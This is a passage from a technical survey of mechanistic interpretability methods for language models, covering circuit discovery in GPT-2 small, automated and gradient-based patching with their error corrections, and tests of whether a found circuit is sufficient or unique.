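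The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but they pass on the position of the first. Tracing back another step showed how that position reaches the second "John". Duplicate token heads there attend directly to the first "John", while induction heads reach the same result indirectly. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences. After "A B ... A", they attend to B and raise its logit. To find B, they rely on previous token heads, which have already marked B's position as coming after A. In this circuit, the same attention pattern marks where "John" appeared before. Wang and colleagues didn't establish how the induction heads encode this position, and they lacked time for some checks of the duplicate token heads.

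Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by disabling all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the corrupted sentences. They expected this to break the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Repeating the path test on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over. The count of eight backups is partly arbitrary because it depends on a 2 percent cutoff, and only four of them behave much like the original name movers. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

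Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift made the model incorrectly prefer "John" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

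The 26 heads are 18 percent of the model's heads, but the circuit uses each one only at particular tokens, so it includes only 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and position. With the remaining heads disabled, the circuit reaches 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. It leaves the role of the MLPs mostly unexplained. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together destroyed the behaviour.

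### Automating the search with ACDC

Each step of this work required researchers to choose which path to test next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLPs as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,900 edges at their usual level of detail, which separates each head's queries, keys and values. The algorithm then prunes the graph:

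1. Choose a set of prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. Save the activations from the corrupted prompts.
2. Start at the output node with the full graph.
3. Take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the corrupted value.
4. Compute how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. If the increase is less than $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
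5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back through the graph towards the input.

In symbols, if $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC removes the edge from $w$ to $v$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A removed edge continues to carry its corrupted value during all later tests. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

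With $\tau = 0.0575$ and 50 sentences from one indirect object template, ACDC took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor and returned a circuit with nine heads. All nine were among Wang and colleagues' 26. That run used a coarser graph that didn't split the heads into queries, keys and values. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

In another task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges for this task. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges included all five component types in the known circuit.

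ACDC missed the two negative name movers in the nine-head run. It found them only at a much lower threshold, 0.00398, where it kept 443 edges and also included heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, the negative heads did not appear at any threshold. This is expected because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit increases the logit difference. An algorithm that maximises this difference can therefore produce a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the model.

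The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which circuit it finds. If two edges form an OR gate, removing the first one tested does no harm, so ACDC discards it. The other is then essential, so the final circuit contains only the edge tested second. Conmy and colleagues report one task on which the order affected their results.

They also measured how well ACDC separates edges in the hand-made circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the indirect object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence but 0.59 with the logit difference. Some of the error may come from the hand-made circuits, which can include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. To avoid this problem, Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it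 replaced activations with zeros, but with corrupted activations it scored only 0.20 on the program that reverses lists. The right kind of intervention therefore varies by task, and researchers can't know in advance which one suits a new task.

### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from the slope of the output. Let $m(a)$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation $a$ with the rest of the input fixed. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$, and its true effect is $m(a') - m(a)$. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

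$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

so the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

The estimate is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the metric is to each entry of $a$. If an activation changes by 0.5 and the metric rises by 4 per unit of change, the estimate is 2.

The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) explains. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give $a$ and $a'$ for every component. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the metric back through the layers, which gives the gradient for every activation at once. Developers use the same backward computation to train networks.

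Edge attribution patching (EAP) extends the idea to connections. Because the residual stream is a sum, corrupting only the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $u' - u$, and the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = (u' - u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_v$ is the input of $v$. The forward passes have already supplied every difference and the backward pass every gradient. Scoring another edge therefore requires only one more multiplication of two vectors, with no further run of the model.

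In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 to find a circuit for one indirect object prompt in GPT-2 Large. EAP and a refined version, EAP-IG, each took less than ten seconds, making them at least 1,800 times faster.

### Where the gradient fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from $a$ to $a'$. Take the function $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and is flat from there on. If patching moves $a$ from 2 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts

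$$(0 - 2)\times 0 = 0$$

and a component that controls the whole output looks irrelevant. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 2, the gradient at the start is 1 and the prediction is +2, twice the true change of +1.

Similar plateaus occur in language models. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, raising that token's match score changes almost nothing, but lowering it a lot would shift attention to other tokens.

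Integrated gradients solve the problem by averaging the slope along the way from $a$ to $a'$:

$$m(a') - m(a) = (a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a + \alpha(a' - a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 0 while $a$ falls from 2 to 1, and 1 while it falls from 1 to 0. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in $a$, −2, gives the correct answer, −1. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points.

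EAP-IG applies this idea to edges. It moves the token embeddings in even steps between those of the clean and corrupted prompts, computes the gradients at each step, and multiplies their average by each edge's difference. It uses the same steps for every edge, so the number of passes through the model depends on the number of steps and not on the size of the graph. The formula above is exact when only $a$ moves, but EAP-IG changes the whole input at once, so its score for an edge inside the model is still an estimate.

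RelP (Jafari and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RelP as treating each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, equal to the function's output divided by its input on this particular example. For $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 2$, the output is 1, so the constant is ½. The predicted effect of moving $a$ to 0 is again −2 × ½ = −1. The rule happens to be exact for a move to zero, but for a move from 2 to 1 it predicts −½, although the output doesn't change.

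Another rule halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, since both factors would otherwise receive full credit for the same product. RelP also blocks gradients through queries and keys, so it treats attention weights as given. This simplifies the estimates but leaves out influences on where heads attend. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. A trace under these rules could show the name movers copying "Mary" but would omit how the S-inhibition heads lead them to attend to that name.

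### Diagnosing and correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the errors come from. Writing $\delta$ for $a' - a$, they split the error of the first-order estimate into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as $a$ changes. If $m(a) = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 8.

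Zhang and Wang found that this correction can't be computed from the shape of the nonlinear function at the patched neuron, because most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network differed from that of the neuron's own function by factors of 2 to 66, with almost no correlation between them. Corrections based on the neuron alone gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

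Their alternative computes $H\delta$ without building the enormous matrix $H$, by differentiating a second time through the whole network. This takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. For large changes, they divide the move from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name tasks use indirect object sentences, and the fact tasks replace one token of a factual prompt with a random one.

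| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

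The five-step correction and integrated gradients each need ten backward passes per head here, and they are about equally accurate. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B, because they apply the method to each head separately. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on their four tasks with larger models.

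On names, five steps removed more than 80 percent of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. On facts, every method remained far off, so a ranking of components for factual recall needs to be checked with real patches. The one-step correction increased the error for Pythia-410M, where the patch changes the activations so much that the correction overshoots. Even at about 40 backward passes per head, a version of the multi-step method had an error of 17.6 percent on this task and integrated gradients had 18.8 percent, although more steps should in theory bring the estimate steadily closer to the true value.

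Because each head needs its own correction, the method gives up some of the speed that makes attribution patching attractive. Zhang and Wang therefore use a reliability score to decide which heads to correct. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by that of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A value near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those with errors over 50 percent, but 64 percent of the flags were false alarms. That is acceptable for a screening test, since a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary correction. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components above a lower cutoff of 0.1 achieved 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. However, a value near zero does not guarantee that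 the estimate is accurate. For $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 2$, the gradient and curvature are both zero, so neither reveals that the function drops once $a$ falls below 1. Using five steps would be much more accurate, predicting −0.8.

The corrections can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. After correction, it ranks 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, although Wang and colleagues had classified it as a previous token head. The overall gain on this task was small, since attribution patching already identified 95 percent of the top 20 heads and the correction identified all of them.

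### Components that matter together

Even a perfect estimate of each component's separate effect can give the wrong set of components. The backup name movers have little effect while the name movers work, so ranking components by their separate effects would place them low. Adding up separate scores also ignores how two changes can strengthen or cancel each other.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured such interactions in GPT-2 small. They patched pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers, and subtracted the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. The differences were often large, and could be positive or negative. They then looked for the set of components, up to a chosen size, with the largest joint effect. They could not check every set, because there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose just 14 of GPT-2 small's 144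 heads.

Their method replaces the yes-or-no choice for each component with a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what the component would normally compute from its current input, and $h'_i$ is its saved value from the altered prompt. A dial at 0 keeps the computed value, and a dial at 1 replaces it entirely with the saved one. Because the dials can move gradually, gradient descent can adjust all of them together to increase their joint effect. One penalty, on the dials' total, pushes most of them towards 0, and another discourages values between 0 and 1. Both penalties grow during the search. At the end, the method selects every component whose dial is above 0.5.

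Most of the tests concern gender bias. For example, the prompt "The technician told the customer that she" can continue with the customer paying or the technician having finished the repair. Yan and colleagues replaced attention weights with those from the same prompt after changing "she" to "he", and measured how much this raised the probability of the anti-stereotypical ending relative to the stereotypical one. A score of 0.39 means this ratio rose by 39 percent. The measure averages over all the tokens of each ending, so it covers more than one prediction, but the researchers supply both endings in advance.

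They compared their search with two simpler methods. One ranks heads by their separate effects and takes the top ones. The other, a greedy search, adds one head at a time, testing every remaining candidate at each step. The table gives each method's score and running time in minutes for choosing 10 percent of the heads on the WinoBias dataset.

| Model | Top separate effects | Greedy search | Gradient-based search |
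|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.108 (1.5) | 0.111 (68) | 0.109 (2.6) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.374 (8.2) | 0.391 (1,002) | 0.381 (5.3) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.523 (63) | Not reported | 0.546 (11) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 (27) | Not reported | 0.752 (5.8) |

In the GPT-2 models, joint search improves the score only slightly, so the separate effects are a good guide to which heads matter. The large gain in Llama-3.2-1B suggests that interactions matter much more there, but on a similar dataset, WinoGender, the simple ranking beat the joint search in that model, 0.450 to 0.366, when both chose 10 percent of the heads. In GPT-2 medium, the joint search ran 229 times faster than greedy search on WinoGender and reached nearly the same score.

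The search could also handle MLP neurons, but when Yan and colleagues pooled them with attention heads, it selected almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 neurons in its MLP outputs and only 384 heads. Treating each MLP layer as one component gave a more balanced selection, so the results depend on how researchers divide up the model as well as on what the search maximises. Components that oppose an effect don't increase it, so a search for the largest joint effect can leave them out even if the model normally uses them, as ACDC can when it uses the logit difference.

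## Testing whether a circuit is sufficient

ACDC and the faster search methods always return some set of heads and edges, even if it accounts poorly for the model's behaviour. The usual check is to run the circuit with the rest of the model disabled and see whether it still gives the same answers. A circuit that passes can do the task, but the full model may also rely on parts outside it, and other circuits may also pass.

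### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect object circuit by three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit. They define

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[f(C(X); X)\big]$$

where $X$ is a random prompt from the task, $C(X)$ is the output with everything outside $C$ disabled, and $f$ is the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A circuit is faithful if the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46, out of a logit difference of 3.56 in the full model, which is where the figure of 87 percent comes from.

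Faithfulness is easy to achieve. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit with half as many heads, leaving out all the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its gap was only 0.1, so on this criterion alone it looks better than the circuit they proposed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which a faithful circuit can leave out an active unit. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. With B set to 0, A alone still reproduces the output exactly, so {A} is a faithful circuit. The same is true of {B}, but each circuit omits a unit that is active whenever the input is 1.

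Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. It requires that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In other words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after the same parts have gone from both. Take $C$ = {A} and remove A. The circuit is now empty and always outputs 0, while the model still has B and answers correctly, so the circuit is incomplete.

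Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, a circuit padded with useless parts. For every component $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ matters because of redundancy. In the circuit {A, B}, removing A changes nothing while B is there, but once B is gone, removing A destroys the behaviour. A therefore belongs in the circuit.

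All 26 heads in the indirect object circuit passed the minimality test, but some passed narrowly. The weakest head changed the result by about 1 percent of the original logit difference, even with a favourable choice of $K$.

Completeness is harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads and found small gaps. They then searched greedily for bad cases, adding to $K$ whichever node increased the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference. The sets with these large gaps mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The cruder circuit did much worse on the random and whole-class tests, but about equally badly in the greedy search. The 26-head circuit is a better account than the cruder one, but it misses some of the ways the model does the task.

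### Three different claims

A statement such as "these heads perform the task" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the heads are sufficient, so the behaviour survives when the other components carry no useful information. It can mean that they are necessary, so the behaviour breaks without them. Or it can mean that they are the only mechanism, so no different set of components would pass the same tests.

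In the OR network, {A} is sufficient but neither necessary nor unique, because {B} is also sufficient. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since {A} and {B} are the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a short proof that no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any such rule must score them equally.

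### Parts that look unnecessary because others compensate

Disabling the three name movers does little harm because the backup heads compensate, so the name movers look almost unnecessary. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had produced the backup heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. They measured the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into token scores, and the total effect by replacing that output with the layer's output on other prompts and recording the change in the answer's logit.

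For most layers and prompts, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing the output removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures were barely correlated except in the late layers.

When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than it normally does, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They couldn't tell whether layer 20 replaces only the lost contribution to the answer or also the information that other layers would have read from layer 18.

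Heimersheim and Nanda, citing the same paper, put the compensation at about 70 percent. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

Some of the mismatch between direct and total effects may also arise because layers correct each other even when nothing has been disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed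 the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

This affects ablation results. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the answer's logit and the next layer subtracts 0.3 in response. Removing the first layer also removes the correction, so the logit falls by only 0.7, even though no backup component has compensated. Many of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2, one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern. Researchers relying on experience with those circuits may therefore underestimate the problem in newer models.

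### A successful patch in the wrong place

Compensation hides components that matter. The opposite error is also possible, in which a patch changes the answer as predicted but acts on something the model doesn't use. It can occur when researchers patch a single direction within an activation and leave the rest alone. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction $v$ of length 1, they compute

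$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

so that the activation matches prompt A along $v$ and prompt B in every other respect. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions for which such patches have the desired effect.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later component uses it. The second can change the output, but has the same value on both prompts. If the activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, patching the whole activation doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0.

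Patching only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$, because the two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction. The result is (0, 1). The second coordinate becomes 1, a value it takes on neither prompt, and the output changes. The patch works because the diagonal combines the first coordinate, which differs between the prompts, with the second, which affects the output. The model normally uses neither coordinate to tell the prompts apart.

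In GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction that does carry the position, and confirmed its role with separate experiments on the mechanism. A warning sign is a component that does nothing when patched whole but has a strong effect when patched along one direction. In principle, such a component could contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction of this kind.

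The finding may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where tracing doesn't find it. ROME makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix, and Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such a change. An edit could therefore work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, even if the fact isn't stored in that layer.

Wu and colleagues, who had used DAS to study larger models, published a reply in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), one of the reply's arguments was that an explanation found this way is still useful because it can be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good defence of DAS as a means of control, but it doesn't answer the objection of Makelov and colleagues, which concerns whether the model itself uses the direction on ordinary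 prompts.

### Testing what the parts compute

A circuit can contain the right components even when the explanation of what they do is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the explanation as well. The researcher first states what information each component carries. They can then replace any component's activation with its activation on another prompt, provided the two prompts match on that information. If a component supposedly carries nothing relevant, the replacement can come from any prompt. The replacements continue back through the circuit to the input. If the explanation is right, they should not affect performance.

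Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with their outputs from a sentence that had new names in the same positions. If the heads passed on only the position of the first "John", this swap would not have changed the logit difference. It reduced the difference by 31 percent, so the heads must pass on more than the position.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a hypothesis can pass without explaining anything. An extreme example is the hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the prompt. It would pass automatically because it permits no replacement except by an identical prompt.

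In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains superfluous parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

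### How the replacement value affects the score

Disabling a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value can determine whether a circuit passes. In the OR network, {A} is perfectly faithful when B is set to 0. If B is set to 1, the output is always 1, so {A} gives the wrong answer whenever the input is 0.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used average activations over the corrupted sentences, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve each word's grammatical role. The 87 percent therefore depends on both the circuit and these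 decisions. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores for published transformer circuits are very sensitive to such details, even seemingly minor ones.

The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardises the procedure so that search methods can be compared, and it scores circuits over a range of sizes. It uses one score for how well a circuit does the task and another for how closely it matches the full model, which a single percentage can fail to distinguish. The second score penalises any departure from the full model, including better performance, so a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers could do well on the first score and poorly on the second.

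### How many circuits can pass

Researchers can test every circuit in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

To find out what each neuron in these circuits might be computing, they then listed every assignment of logic gates to neurons that fitted the activations. There were 536 assignments per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The 85 circuits must overlap a great deal because there are only six hidden neurons, so the total exaggerates how different the explanations are. But the explanations do differ in which neurons take part and which logical steps lead to the answer.

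Interchange interventions, the stricter test that Geiger and colleagues introduced, also didn't identify a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to every swap exactly as each algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

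Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are nothing like language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Nobody can count the circuits in a large transformer, but results on the indirect object task suggest that the problem persists at least in GPT-2 small, where the proposed circuit and one with half as many heads both reproduce most of the behaviour.

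### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that work on neural networks needs protection against similar errors. In one demonstration, probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, even though the model's weights were random.

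The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the model. If $T$ is the score of an explanation, such as a circuit's faithfulness, and there are $B$ randomised copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator counts the copies that score at least as well as the real model. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5 percent threshold.

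The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 randomised copies of BERT. The probes read sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT with better than chance accuracy, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

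These experiments don't test circuits directly. The closest evidence comes from Méloux and colleagues, who also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This is less of a problem than the salmon result, because such a network really does compute the gate and some circuit in it must be responsible. It does show that the multiplicity isn't a product of training. For a language model, comparison with a fully randomised model is a weak test, because the random model can't do the task at all. Randomising only some of the layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, would be a more demanding test.

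### What patching in both directions can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung is association, such as using a probe to predict refusal from an activation. The next is intervention, where changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt if the activation had been different.

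On their account, activation patching supports a claim on the middle rung, that replacing these components changes the output on average over the prompts tested. It does not show that the components are necessary or that no others could produce the same effect, though researchers often write as if it did. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. That judgment depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely.

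They call testing with both noising and denoising "one practical step" towards closing the gap. It works very well in the OR network, where the two kinds of result together reveal two routes, each sufficient and neither necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if a circuit must also predict the effects of setting A or B individually, only {A, B} is correct in every case.

A candidate circuit can pass both the noising and denoising tests without being the whole mechanism. Suppose A copies the input, B copies A, and the output copies B. Denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A breaks it, so A is both sufficient and necessary in the patching sense. The same is true of B. Adding an irrelevant component to either candidate would not change the results. Path patching could resolve this example, but in a large network the redundant routes may vary from prompt to prompt,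 and no one knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim, which patching can't establish without further assumptions. This seems too strict for a single prompt, because a researcher can run it again with one activation changed. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as the component's absence, since replacing its activation with zeros, averages or corrupted values can give different results, and whether backup heads should be free to respond. The name movers are nearly dispensable if the backup heads can take over, but might be essential if those heads are held at their normal outputs. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that anyone claiming necessity must specify what is held fixed, and they list the question of when patching can be used to answer a counterfactual question as an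 open problem.

### Neurons that guarantee an answer

Some researchers give up on finding the unique mechanism and look for any small set of units that guarantees the output. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, define a rule $r$ as a set of neurons with a fixed activation for each. The precision of the rule on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Prec}(r, x) = P_{x'}\big[f(x' \mid do(r)) = f(x)\big]$$

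where $x'$ is a slightly altered version of the prompt, $f$ gives the model's next token, and $do(r)$ means that the neurons are held at their fixed values. If the precision is at least 0.9, the rule counts as a sufficient condition for that token. Unlike a test on one fixed set of prompts, this requires the answer to survive changes such as deleted words or an added neutral phrase.

The search starts with neurons ranked by their contribution to the output in an attribution graph, which maps the influences behind one prediction. It adds a neuron only if doing so raises the precision, stops adding when precision reaches 0.9, and then removes any unnecessary neurons. The table shows the percentage of altered prompts on which Gemma-2-2B's answer stayed the same.

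| Neurons held fixed | Sentiment of sentences | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 by contribution | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Top 5 by contribution | 40.9 | 48.7 |
| Top 10 by contribution | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| WASD | 91.9 | 92.6 |

On the sentiment task, WASD needed only 1.5 neurons on average. The comparison somewhat favours WASD because it selects neurons for precision, while the graph ranks them by contribution. Still, the low scores of the graph's top-ranked neurons show that a large contribution to an answer on one prompt doesn't make a neuron sufficient for that answer on similar prompts.

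It is less certain that the model normally relies on the WASD neurons. Yu and colleagues hold each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation they recorded for it on the altered prompts. At that strength, one or two neurons may force an answer that the model usually reaches by combining many weaker signals, or may act through a pathway that ordinary activations never engage. Holding the same neurons at activations they reach on real prompts would be a better test.

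## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Yu and colleagues took their candidate neurons from an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the usual way of building one. Most of the graph's nodes are features with labels such as "Digital" or "say DAG", so a reader can follow individual steps from the prompt to the answer, which a list of important heads doesn't allow. But to get readable nodes and exact links between them, the researchers trace a modified copy of the model. They worked with 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

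### Replacing the MLPs with features

Attention is linear when its weights are held fixed, so most of the remaining difficulty is in the MLPs. One sparse autoencoder can split the activation before an MLP into features, and another can split the activation after it. But a researcher still has to go through thousands of neurons to connect a feature before the MLP to one after it, and the strength of that connection changes from prompt to prompt.

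A transcoder replaces the MLP instead. It reads the same input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output, using a much wider layer in which few units are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

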